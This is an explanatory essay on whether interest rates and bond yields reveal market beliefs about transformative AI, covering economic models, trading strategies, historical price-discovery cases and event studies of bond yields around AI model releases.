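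It is uncertain how well this fits the market for Treasury bonds. Pension funds, banks and foreign governments hold large amounts of them, and wealthy investors who own shares can trade them too. If such investors were confident of a boom, they would sell bonds yielding almost nothing and buy shares. In Maresca's model, the very large equity premium suggests that they are far from confident or cannot make this trade on a large enough scale.

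The wealthy might also fail to spend their gains. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 model by the economist Ricardo Caballero in which the profits from an AI boom go mostly to households that save a larger share of their wealth as they get richer. Their extra saving pushes rates down, so under these assumptions, giving more weight to the rich weakens the case for high rates. Evidence that richer households save a larger share of their income supports the saving assumption, though nobody has observed households whose wealth was about to rise fifty-fold.

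Investors who fear being displaced by AI can also protect themselves by buying shares in the companies that would displace them. Andrew Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) attributes part of the high price of AI shares to this motive. The hedge is incomplete because investors cannot buy a stake in all the AI businesses that would gain, and it weakens as extinction becomes more likely because nobody would be left to collect. The more protection these shares offer, the less reason their owners have to hold bonds for safety.

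### When the same fear raises rates

Fear of losing wages to AI can also push interest rates far above what the simple rule predicts. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect AI to take over all human labor and the wages to go to whoever is wealthy when it arrives.

The model keeps the 2023 post's growth rates before and after transformative AI, and its σ of 1. On the day AI arrives, household i receives a share of the AI workforce proportional to

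(kᵢ / K)^λ

where kᵢ is the capital it owns, K is the average, and λ measures how much wealth matters. At λ = 0 everyone gets an equal share, and the model reduces to the one in Chow and colleagues' paper without the risk of extinction. At λ = 1 a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labor.

When λ is above zero, a unit of capital earns the ordinary return and also increases its owner's claim on future wages. That increase is worth roughly the probability that AI arrives next year, times λ/k, times the value of all the wages that AI will earn afterwards. Because bonds don't increase this claim, households would borrow without limit to buy capital unless bonds paid much more. The interest rate therefore rises until households no longer gain by borrowing to buy capital.

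Maresca took the dates of AI's arrival from Ajeya Cotra's forecasts and from Metaculus, a platform that pools people's probability estimates without real-money trading. The rates below are for the first year, before AI arrives.

| Importance of wealth (λ) | One-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
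| 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 12.88% | 17.70% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

Most of the increase comes from letting wealth matter at all, and making it matter more adds little. The households in the model start out equal and save equally, so although they consume less in the years before AI, they end up with the same shares they would have had anyway. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma.

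Some of the model's predictions are hard to believe. Households save about 80% of economic output, which Maresca himself calls extreme. He expects borrowing limits and differences in belief to moderate this result. The model also depends heavily on the assumption that capital counts toward the share of AI labor and bonds do not. If all wealth counted equally, people would have no strategic reason to prefer capital, and the gap between the returns on capital and bonds would disappear. The assumption is reasonable if AI arrives suddenly and its owners keep the gains, but less so if people can sell their bonds and buy capital when they see AI coming.

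In both of Maresca's models, workers expect to lose their wages and save in response. In the 2025 model, they can buy the assets that AI will make valuable, so bonds must pay more to compete. In the 2026 model, many of them cannot, so they put their savings into bonds and drive the yield down. Maresca writes, in a passage that Blockworks quotes, that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", and he does not treat the later result as a correction. A real rate of 3% would be strong evidence against short timelines under the first model and almost no evidence under the second. To choose between the models, we would need to know who buys government bonds and what else those buyers could own.

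### New things to buy

Consumption smoothing assumes that extra spending matters less to people as they get richer. Trammell's other objection was that AI might invent things so desirable that this stops being true. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* includes a short version of the argument by Nicholas Decker, who observes that growth brings better goods as well as more of them. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. If goods improve greatly while their prices stay the same, a dollar will buy more satisfaction later than it does now, so people will want to save it, and interest rates could fall as advanced AI arrives.

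The example is weaker than the principle it illustrates. When a television improves but its price stays the same, statisticians already try to count the improvement as a price cut, so some of it appears in measured growth, g. For rates to stay low, new products must not only raise real consumption but also keep people from becoming satiated as it rises.

A small change to the rule gives an idea of how much more. Let a be the yearly rate at which new products increase the value of an extra dollar to someone whose real consumption stays the same. Then

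r = ρ + σg − a

If growth rises from 2% to 30% and σ is 1, *a* has to be about 28% a year to keep the real rate at 3%. After a decade, an extra dollar would have to be worth more than ten times as much to a person with the same real consumption. Longer life is perhaps the best candidate for a product that could have this effect. In the comments on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, a post on the same argument, Trammell agreed that longer life could make money more valuable to the rich, depending on the price of extra years and how steeply it rises for people who have already bought 100 of them.

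His judgment was more cautious than his original comment might suggest. New goods have historically slowed the decline in the value of extra consumption but have not reversed it. He therefore expected the value of an extra dollar to fall if growth accelerated, and expected most investors to think so too. On that view, the possibility of new products means that no one can infer beliefs about AI directly from interest rates, but a low rate remains evidence that most investors do not expect transformative AI soon. Chow and colleagues have accepted the point as a caveat. New goods lower the effective value of σ, but with growth at 30% even a much smaller σ implies high rates.

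### The deflation floor in TIPS

Another objection is that the usual calculation of the real yield on TIPS leaves out their protection against deflation. When TIPS mature, the Treasury pays back at least the original principal, even if consumer prices have fallen. If AI caused prices to fall over the whole life of the bond, its owner would receive more than inflation adjustment alone would give.

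The error could be large. Suppose a bond with an original principal of $1,000 makes a single payment after 30 years, and prices halve in the meantime. Adjusting for deflation would reduce the payment to $500, but the floor keeps it at $1,000. The buyer gets twice as much purchasing power as the quoted yield implies, or about 2.3 percentage points more each year. If the quoted yield were 1.6%, the real return would be 3.9%, and investors who expected an AI boom might appear not to expect one.

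This would require deflation on a scale that central banks work to prevent, and a co-author of the 2023 post said he would bet against it. Ordinary Treasury yields also show little sign that investors expect it. If investors expected prices to fall for 30 years, ordinary Treasury bonds should yield less than the real return, because each dollar they repay would buy more. They yield more than TIPS. A small chance of severe deflation could still give the floor some value, but less on older TIPS, because their principal has already risen with inflation and prices would have to fall back below their level at issue before the floor helped.

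Index-linked gilts, the British counterpart of TIPS, provide a further check because they have no such floor. If the floor were hiding an expected boom, gilts should have had higher quoted yields than TIPS. Instead, the British ten-year real yield was 1.8 percentage points lower at the end of 2022. The two countries differ in other ways, but the floor cannot explain why British investors accepted such low yields.

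## The case that markets are mistaken or not looking

A simpler reply to the interest-rate argument is that investors are wrong. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the hedge fund Situational Awareness, told his clients on 24 November 2026 that superintelligence would arrive in 2028 and that most of today's companies would lose their value on the way (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*). *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026) reports that he thought more than 400 of the S&P 500 companies might end up with limited value. Few investors can share this view, or they would not pay today's prices for those companies.

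### Why a wrong price could last

One explanation is that few traders have studied the question. Aschenbrenner argued in a 2024 essay that he was one of the few people who saw the future clearly (Son, 2026, *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*). Inattention was a reasonable explanation for bond prices in January 2023, when ChatGPT was a month old. It is a weaker one now that banks publish notes on how AI productivity might affect yields, although a trader can follow AI closely without ever considering economic growth of 30% a year.

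Many buyers of long bonds don't need a view on growth. A pension fund that owes $100 of purchasing power in 30 years can buy an inflation-linked bond for about $62 at a real yield of 1.6% and know that it can pay. If yields later rise, the bond loses value, but the cost of covering the debt falls by the same amount. Life insurers buy long bonds for similar reasons. British pension funds are large buyers of inflation-linked gilts, which probably helps explain why a 50-year gilt could sell at a real yield of −2.4%.

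Other traders could offset this demand by selling, but they face obstacles that economists call limits to arbitrage. A trader who thinks a bond is too expensive can short it, which means borrowing the bond, selling it and buying it back later, ideally for less. Her gain or loss depends on the bond's duration, which is roughly the percentage by which its price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. Suppose she has $1 million and shorts $3 million of bonds with a duration of 20 years. If yields fall by 1.5 points before they rise, the bonds gain about 35% and she loses her whole $1 million. Yields can move that far within a year, and in 2022 they rose by more than 1.5 points.

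Chow and colleagues acknowledged this risk in their 2023 post, along with the risk that AI kills everyone before the bet pays off. They argued that the second risk matters only if disaster comes overnight and investors suspect nothing until then. They also doubted that skilled traders would ignore an error worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

A trader can run out of cash before the market corrects an error, however large the error is. But limits to arbitrage mostly affect people who borrow. An investor who already owns long bonds can sell them and hold cash, with no lender to demand repayment. For yields to stay far too low, most of these investors must also be unaware of the case for short timelines, unconvinced by it, or indifferent to it.

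### Two cases in which share prices revealed a hidden fact

The space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986. *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) examines that day's trading in the shuttle's four main contractors. The news reached traders at 11:47. Five minutes later, the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, because sell orders far outnumbered buy orders. Its shares ended the day down 11.9%, while the other three companies lost between 2.1% and 3.3%. More than four months later, a presidential commission blamed the seals in Morton Thiokol's boosters.

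The $200 million fall in Morton Thiokol's market value also roughly matched Maloney and Mulherin's estimate of its eventual costs, which were mostly lost profits on future contracts. The blog post *efficient markets and challenger* (2016) suggests that the company's shares fell further than the other contractors' simply because it depended more on NASA. NASA provided 18% of its sales, against 9% to 12% for the others, but Maloney and Mulherin calculated that this would explain a fall of only about 4.5%.

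It is less clear how traders knew. In the first half hour, the other three companies' shares fell by 5% to 9%, about as much as Morton Thiokol's had fallen when trading resumed, and the prices separated only later. Some Morton Thiokol engineers had advised against launching that morning because they suspected the seals. The researchers found no recorded sales by company insiders that day, but junior staff did not have to report their trades. The market could also have picked the right company by chance, since a random guess among the four would be right a quarter of the time.

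The lithium case is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, wanted to know which metal the new hydrogen bomb used. He looked up the companies that produced the candidate metals, saw that one company's share price had soared, and wrote a paper naming lithium. RAND suppressed the paper. Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructed the study from daily prices around the test of 1 March 1954.

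| Period | Lithium Corp. of America | Three producers of other metals | Dow Jones index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months before the test | +73% | −12% to +10% | +5% |
| March 1954 | +28% | −5% to +20% | +3% |
| Test to end of 1954 | +224% | +49% to +84% | +36% |
| All of 1954 | +461% | +61% to +64% | +43% |

Chow and colleagues cited the 461% rise as a response to the tests, but that figure covers the whole year, and the price had already risen by 73% before the test. The other producers' shares did not stay flat either. Lithium's role was not a complete secret, since the Wall Street Journal had called it the key to a "new top-secret hydrogen bomb" on 28 January 1954. The company's ordinary business was also growing quickly, and profits nearly doubled in the first half of the year.

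Lithium Corp. still stands out from the other companies in every period. Struby's *Explosive returns* (2024) confirmed Alchian's finding with more rigorous tests, though the results depend somewhat on which months count as normal. The case shows that investors combined scattered clues, some of them in print, faster than most readers did.

### Cases in which investors were slow

Lithium is another example of slow pricing. In September 1952, *Popular Science* suggested that lithium might fuel hydrogen bombs. Lithium Corp. shares began 1953 at $5.25 and ended it at $5.125. Investors may have had good reason to wait, since the magazine called the idea pure speculation and even the bomb's designers were unsure that it would work. But anyone who bought because of the article had to hold the shares for more than a year before they paid off.

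EntreMed, a small biotechnology company, is a clearer case of inattention. On Sunday, 3 May 1998, the New York Times ran a front-page story about its cancer research, and the next day its shares closed at about $52, up from $12 on Friday. The economists Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev later pointed out that the journal *Nature* and several newspapers, including the Times, had reported the same research more than five months earlier.

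The 2020 pandemic is the most familiar example to people with short AI timelines. China locked down Wuhan on 23 January, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency a week later. The S&P 500 nevertheless rose to a record high on 19 February, then lost a third of its value in less than five weeks. Anyone who extrapolated the early growth in cases could have seen the danger sooner, although in mid-February containment might still have worked.

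AI today resembles the COVID-19 pandemic in February 2020 more than it resembles the Challenger disaster, whose cause some people already suspected. As with the pandemic then, most of the evidence about AI is public, the trend is exponential, and there is no close precedent.

But share prices caught up with the pandemic within weeks, and EntreMed's caught up in a day once people noticed the news. If bond investors were wrong about AI in January 2023, they have had almost four years of public argument and rapid progress in which to notice. Inattention alone is a poor explanation for an error lasting that long, so limits to arbitrage would have to explain much of it. Low yields may also have been a sensible response to the evidence of 2023, with investors revising their views gradually since then.

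### Betting against long bonds

Chow and colleagues told readers who disagreed with the market to bet that real rates would rise. The simplest way was to short LTPZ, a fund that holds long-term TIPS and had a duration of 20 years. Other funds, such as TBF, short ordinary Treasury bonds for the investor.

They estimated that $1 trillion was at stake in Treasury bonds alone. Investors outside the government held about $17 trillion of these bonds, with an average duration of four years. If yields rose by three points, as Ajeya Cotra's timeline implied, the bonds would lose 12% of their value, or about $2 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years to run accounted for 55% of that loss, which was rounded down to $1 trillion. This is an estimate of what bondholders would lose. No trader could have made that much, because selling on such a scale would itself have pushed prices down.

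The 30-year real yield did rise, but by 1.71 points rather than three, from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 3.31% on 3 December 2026, according to 第一财经's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026). Multiplying that rise by a duration of 20 gives a price fall of 34%. This simple formula overstates the loss for a move this large, because each further rise in yield takes its percentage off an already lower price. Compounding gives a fall of 29%.

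The short seller keeps only part of that. She owes the bonds' owner the income from the bonds, which is the real yield plus inflation, but she earns interest on the cash from the sale. The table tracks a $100 short sale of LTPZ made at the start of January 2023, before fees. It assumes inflation of 3% a year and interest of 4.5%, close to the US averages for 2023 to 2025.

| | Yield stays at 1.6% until December 2026 | Actual, 31 March 2026 | Actual, 3 December 2026 |
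|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year real yield | 1.6% | 2.75% | 3.31% |
| Price fall | 0% | 21% | 29% |
| Cost of returning the bonds, with income owed | $120 | $94 | $88 |
| Cash from the sale, with interest | $119 | $116 | $119 |
| Profit | about $0 | $22 | $31 |

The trade made about $31 for every $100 of bonds sold, or roughly 7% a year. It would have cost almost nothing if yields had not moved, because cash paid unusually high interest. If cash had earned only 2%, the trade would have made about $20, or lost more than $10 if yields had not moved.

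Ordinary 30-year Treasury yields rose less, from about 4.0% to 5.4%. By the post's arithmetic, that would have cost holders of long bonds about $0.5 trillion, half of the estimated sum. A fund such as TTT, which shorts ordinary bonds with threefold leverage, would have gained about 76% by the same simple arithmetic, compared with the post's 162% for a three-point rise. The actual return would differ because these funds reset their leverage daily, which can cost a lot when prices swing back and forth.

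### Borrowing on the strength of short timelines

The post also suggested borrowing. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will die out within a year expects to repay, on average, only $5 of a $10 interest-free loan, so she should want to borrow more until the interest rate reaches 100%. Under the interest-rate rule, expecting to be rich is also a reason to borrow.

Chow and colleagues thought philanthropists could use this reasoning to fund AI safety work now instead of later, an approach they called "impatient philanthropy". Unlike someone who shorts bonds, a borrower can spend the money straight away, so she benefits even if yields never rise before a catastrophe.

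She could be wrong about the date. At a real interest rate of 3%, $100,000 borrowed for 30 years grows into a debt of about $243,000 in today's money, which she would have to repay if AI had neither made her rich nor killed her. Most people also borrow at much higher rates than the government does, which reduces or eliminates the advantage. The paper recommends only that philanthropists take account of any gap between the market's interest rate and their own, not that they radically rethink their plans.

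### Betting on AI companies

Buying shares paid far better than shorting bonds. The share price of Nvidia, which designs AI chips, rose more than tenfold between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. Picking Nvidia is easy in hindsight, so the record of someone who bet on short timelines in advance is more informative.

Aschenbrenner, whom Chow and colleagues thanked for comments on their post, opened his fund in July 2024. He bought shares in companies that supply data centers and bet against software companies that AI might displace. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) lists returns of 67%, 33% and 56% for the last three quarters of 2025, and 439% for the first half of 2026. Those returns would have turned $100 into about $1,870 in 15 months, but they exclude the fund's first nine months.

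The fund had also borrowed heavily. Son reported leverage of up to 400%. If that means $4 of shares for every $1 of clients' money, a 25% fall in the shares would wipe out the clients' money. In July 2026, semiconductor shares dropped, and the fund's banks demanded more cash. Aschenbrenner could not raise it and had to sell most of the fund's shares at a discount to Citadel, a much larger hedge fund (Cassidy, 2026, *What Does the Humbling of Leopold Aschenbrenner Mean for the A.I. Bubble?*). The fund's assets shrank from $45 billion to around $10 billion. In the first week of August, the S&P 500 reached a record high.

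By the end of September, the $1,870 would have fallen to about $650. The fund was still up 88.5% for the year, but clients who joined at the start of July had lost 65%. AI shares fell further in October, which these figures do not include, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. Aschenbrenner admitted to an "arrogant West Coast attitude" toward Wall Street and said "the market humbled us". He has stopped borrowing for now but told clients he might start again at lower levels.

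The trader's experience is good evidence for limits to arbitrage. He had been right about AI spending for two years, but within a month he lost most of his fund and had to sell shares he thought were too cheap, even though his forecast for 2028 had not changed.

The success of Aschenbrenner's fund is weak evidence that markets underestimate transformative AI. He correctly predicted enormous spending on data centers, and the suppliers' shares rose. But an investor who expected AI to matter about as much as the internet could have bought the same shares and made the same profit. The fund's July loss is equally weak evidence against his timeline, since it came from falling chip shares and too much debt. There is also a selection problem, because a fund that had bet on short timelines and earned 4% a year would not have made the news.

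The profit from shorting bonds is even weaker evidence about AI. A short seller earns the same amount whether yields rise because investors expect a boom or because governments borrow more. To connect the profit to AI, one would have to show that yields rose when investors learned something new about AI.

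## How bond yields moved when new AI models were released

Long-term bond yields have tended to fall when AI companies release new models. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 release dates, from ChatGPT (30 November 2022) to GPT-5.2 (11 December 2025). On average, Treasury yields fell around these dates, by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too. The interest-rate rule predicts a rise instead, since news of faster AI progress should increase expected growth, the fear of extinction, or both.

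Bond prices rose because yields fell. A fall of ten basis points in the yield adds about 1% to the price of a bond that makes a single payment in ten years. An MIT Sloan article about an earlier version of the study mistakenly reports that bond prices fell.

### Thirty releases and the weeks around them

Andrews and Farboodi studied releases of flagship models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These four companies' models ranked most consistently near the top of Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between models' answers. They chose releases because a new model shows how fast AI is advancing and is less directly tied to company finances than an earnings report. The releases fell on one date in 2022, six in 2023, seven in 2024 and sixteen in 2025.

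The study measured yields over two windows, from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after it, and from 30 before to 30 after. The windows start before the release because some outsiders see a model before the public does. For example, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had access to a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before its release.

With so many releases, the windows overlap, and one day's change in yields may belong to several of them. Andrews and Farboodi therefore estimated a regression that adds up the effects:

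change in yield on day t = Σ α(t − τ) + other news

The sum covers every release date τ whose window includes day t, and α(j) is the typical effect j days after a release (or before it, if j is negative). For example, Claude Opus 4.1 came out on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August, so the regression models the change on 8 August as the typical effect three days after a release plus the typical effect one day after. Adding up the α's across the window gives the total change around a typical release.

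A release can also show less progress than people expected. To separate good news about the speed of progress from bad, the researchers used Metaculus forecasts of when someone will announce the first general AI system. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13.

### Whether chance could explain the fall

Yields move for many reasons, so 30 dates picked at random could also show an average fall. The permutation test measures how often this happens. Andrews and Farboodi ran the regression on 5,000 sets of placebo dates. Each set contained random trading days, with as many in each year as there were real releases. The p-value is the probability of a change at least as extreme as the observed one if releases had no effect.

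This test assumes that release dates are effectively random within each year, but companies may time their releases in response to one another. The time-shift test avoids this problem by keeping the release dates fixed and shifting the whole series of yields forward or backward by up to 199 trading days. Each shift breaks any real connection between releases and yields but preserves the spacing of both. The test needs 199 days of data after the last release, so it excludes the eight releases after 7 July 2025. It also assumes that yields behave the same way throughout the period, which is doubtful because the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates at the start and cutting them at the end.

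The study covers seven maturities of ordinary Treasury bonds and five of TIPS, so one of the twelve may look significant by luck. The corrected p-values below come from comparing the most extreme change among the twelve with the most extreme change that placebo dates or shifted yields produce. A corrected p-value can be lower than the p-value for a single maturity, because another maturity may have moved more.

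| Releases | Test | Ten-year Treasury, 15 days | All bonds, corrected, 15 days | Ten-year Treasury, 30 days | All bonds, corrected, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Permutation | below 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.04 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Time-shift | 0.04 | 0.080 | 0.19 | 0.150 |
| 17 with an earlier forecast | Permutation | below 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.06 | 0.040 |
| 17 with an earlier forecast | Time-shift | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.120 |
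| 13 with a later forecast | Permutation | 0.45 | 0.976 | 0.42 | 0.744 |
| 13 with a later forecast | Time-shift | 0.29 | 1.000 | 0.59 | 1.000 |

The evidence from all 30 releases together is modest. Only one of the four corrected p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Testing two windows also gives two chances to find a result, and Andrews and Farboodi note that doubling the smaller p-value corrects for this. Doubling gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test.

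The results are stronger for the 17 releases that brought the forecast forward, with p-values of 0.014 and 0.06 after the same doubling. Yields did not change significantly on any measure around the other 13 releases.

A significant result in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ, but a third test comes closer. Andrews and Farboodi ranked the releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved, then measured how well the rankings matched. Over 15 days, yields tended to fall more when the forecast moved forward more. The rank correlation was 0.50 for ten-year Treasury bonds and 0.61 for ten-year TIPS, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the corrected p-value was 0.003. Over 30 days, the correlations dropped to 0.15 and 0.22, and the p-value rose to 0.44.

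The p-value of 0.003 is probably too low, because the rank test treats every release as an independent observation. Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro came out on consecutive days in November 2025, so their windows are almost identical and show nearly the same changes in yields and in the forecast.

The result also holds in only one direction. If faster progress lowers yields, slower progress should raise them, but yields did not rise around the 13 disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news. The probability on another Metaculus question, about whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040, rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases and 1.3 points around the 17. This explanation is reasonable but depends almost entirely on releases from 2022 and 2023. By the autumn of 2023 the forecast was already above 95% and had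 little room to rise.

### How the study changed after 2025

The first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), used a smaller sample of 15 releases from 2023 and 2024 and reached a gloomier conclusion. The sample included releases from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that the main 2026 sample leaves out, and the analysis did not separate good news from bad. Average yields fell by more than 12 basis points, and the abstract suggested that new models "may have fueled pessimism" about the effect of AI on growth.

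The study has been titled "Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?" since a September 2025 version. A Marginal Revolution post quoting Andrews and Farboodi's abstract answered "No". But if the releases did move yields, at least some investors think AI could affect the whole economy, for better or worse. Investors who expected nothing unusual from AI would have little reason to trade Treasury bonds because of a new chatbot.

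The July 2026 version doubles the number of releases and adds the Metaculus forecasts. Its abstract no longer mentions pessimism or lower growth, and concludes only that investors "may take seriously the possibility of transformative impacts from AI". The forecasts made the earlier interpretation harder to defend, because yields fell mainly when AI progress was faster than expected.

### What the simple model implies

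Andrews and Farboodi still calculate how much beliefs about growth or extinction would have to change to explain the fall in yields. They use forward rates, the interest rates that investors can lock in today for a loan between two future dates. If a 10-year bond yields 2% and a 20-year bond yields 2.5%, the forward rate for the second decade is about 3%.

In their model, everyone has the same preferences and can insure against any risk. Apart from ordinary economic news, the forward rate between year 10 and year 10 + n is

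forward rate = ρ + h + σg − (σ²/2) × n × v

The first three terms are the same as in the interest-rate rule, except that h now covers post-scarcity as well as extinction. The new term, v, is the variance of investors' beliefs about long-run growth. It matters more at longer horizons because an error in the growth rate compounds.

A change in g or h shifts forward rates by the same amount at every horizon, while a change in uncertainty (v) moves them more at some horizons than at others. Using TIPS, Andrews and Farboodi found that forward rates fell by 0.098 percentage points around the average release, compared with other dates. The fall was nearly the same at every horizon, so changes in uncertainty explain little of it.

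If growth expectations explain the entire 0.098-point fall in yields and σ is 2, each release lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.098/2 = 0.049 points. If h, the annual probability of an extreme outcome, explains the entire fall, each release lowered h by 0.098 points. Any combination of the two effects that produces the same fall in yields fits equally well, although the relative prices of ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS suggest that h was not the only thing that changed.

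Over 30 releases, these small changes add up to 1.47 points of annual growth or 2.93 points of annual probability. A probability cannot fall below zero, so unless it rose at other times, investors must have started with an annual probability of at least 2.9%, or about 26% per decade. It would be surprising if bond investors believed this in late 2022, when real yields were low.

The estimates compare release dates with other dates, so beliefs may well have moved back between releases. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* found that a forward real rate fell by about one percentage point in total across 43 release days but rose by about one point over the whole period. Still, it would be odd for investors to become less hopeful about growth whenever a good AI model came out and more hopeful the rest of the time. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the economic model's assumptions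 implausible and consider other explanations.

### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Investors might believe that faster AI progress is bad for growth, for example because companies could use AI to replace workers without becoming much more productive. Or a new AI model might impress forecasters but convince investors that AI will be an ordinary technology, which would make both extinction and post-scarcity seem less likely. Either belief fits the simple model, but neither is an obvious response to a release that makes general AI look closer.

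A more optimistic explanation is that AI makes government debt safer by speeding up economic growth. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (April 2026), point out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending, which leaves more money to repay bondholders. They use estimates from the Congressional Budget Office, which analyzes the US budget for Congress. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower each year for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue and saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending, such as pensions and health care.

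According to their calculations, 0.1 points of extra growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%. If investors fully priced this in, ordinary Treasury yields would fall by about 70 basis points, although a note in the same post puts the fall at 101. Across the 17 releases in their own count, the ten-year yield fell by nine basis points over fifteen days. To explain that fall, investors would need to expect only about 0.01 points more growth after each release, whichever estimate is used. The simple model requires a much larger change in beliefs, in the opposite direction.

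The explanation depends on Congress saving the extra revenue. Kung, Lustig and Paron note that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years.

It also predicts that insurance against a US default will become cheaper after good AI news, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of five-year credit default swaps on US debt. The gap between corporate and Treasury yields should also widen if Treasury bonds become safer relative to company debt, but it widened only around the 13 disappointing releases.

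These checks weaken the fiscal explanation but do not rule it out. Kung, Lustig and Paron expect about 40% of the fall in yields to come from lower expected inflation and slightly more from a lower term premium. Default swaps measure both poorly. A lower term premium could explain the fall in TIPS yields, but lower expected inflation could not.

Andrews and Farboodi also consider the extra saving of people who grow rich from AI, an explanation they attribute to Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*. In that model, the long-run real interest rate is

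r = ρ / (1 + θW)

where W is the wealth of the owners of capital and θ measures how much they value having it for its own sake.

This explains the event study less well than it first appears to. The January 2026 abstract emphasized that Caballero's wealthier capitalists would accept lower returns. In the July revision, the real interest rate rises during the boom because companies need money to build data centers and other equipment. It falls below its old level only later, and only if optimism lasts until enough equipment is in place. If new models made investors expect such a boom, short-term real yields should have risen and only distant ones fallen. But around the 17 releases that brought the forecast forward, TIPS yields fell most at short maturities.

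Caleb Maresca's 2026 model, in which workers save more because they fear losing their wages, fits this evidence better. The effect on yields in Marginal Revolution's excerpt is negative but muted at all maturities, which roughly matches the small falls in the event study.

The match does not show that this mechanism moved yields, because the event study has no data on who bought bonds or why. A direct test would check whether households that depend on wages, or the pension funds that invest for them, bought more Treasury bonds around releases. Total trading in Treasury bonds did not change unusually. The results do count against Maresca's 2025 model, in which an earlier arrival date would raise yields sharply.

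### Open and closed models

The fall in yields may depend on what kind of model a company releases. All the models in the main 2026 sample are closed, so customers can use them only through the company or its partners. Anyone can download, modify and run an open-weight model. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) examined 24 closed and 23 open-weight releases between late 2022 and August 2025, including models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Yields fell around the closed releases and rose around the open ones.

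| 30-year bond, 15 days after release | Closed models | Open-weight models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Treasury | 13 to 18 basis points lower | 11 to 15 higher | 27 to 30 |
| TIPS | 7 to 10 lower | 7 to 9 higher | 15 to 18 |

Across all 47 releases, the average effect on yields was close to zero. If both types of model count as AI progress, progress itself had no clear effect on yields.

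The gap between open and closed models is better established than the rise in yields around open ones. For ordinary 30-year bonds, the p-value for the gap is below 0.01, while the p-values for the rise range from 0.04 to 0.08. In several of Björkegren's checks, the rise was hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields. The gap is about 12 basis points smaller for TIPS, so part of it reflects expected inflation. He found no clear differences when he divided the releases in other ways, such as by model quality or by whether an open model came from China.

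The fiscal explanation does not fit these results well. A good open model should also raise growth and tax revenue, so yields should fall around the release of both open and closed models. Maresca's explanation fits better if investors expect closed models to concentrate the gains among a few owners and open models to spread them more widely. Another possibility is that open models let many more companies build their own AI systems, and these companies would need to borrow, which would push yields up. Björkegren mentions both the distribution of gains and the demand for credit but does not choose between them.

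Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren found no meaningful difference in how yields moved between releases that shifted the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that shifted it later. Both findings could be right if faster progress lowers yields when the model is closed and raises them when it is open, because the effects would cancel in a sample containing both kinds. Björkegren's estimates differ slightly in this direction but are extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fell around those that shifted the forecast earlier, though the result was less statistically significant.

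### How far to trust the pattern

These results rest on few independent observations. Each window covers 61 trading days, including 30 on each side of the release. With sixteen releases in 2025 and about 250 trading days, the average trading day fell within nearly four windows, and hardly any days fell outside them to serve as a comparison. The regression can separate the effects only if they add up and are the same for every release. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that the estimates may otherwise mix the effects of different days.

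Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude 1, and frightened investors bought Treasury bonds, which pushes yields down. Leaving out any single release date does not change the results much. If certain combinations of two or three dates are left out, yields still fall around the 17 faster releases, but the fall is no longer statistically significant.

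Other news is a less likely explanation for the fall. Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news, and the fall in long-term bond yields remained significant. It also remained significant when they drew the placebo dates from days with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports, jobs reports or Treasury auctions.

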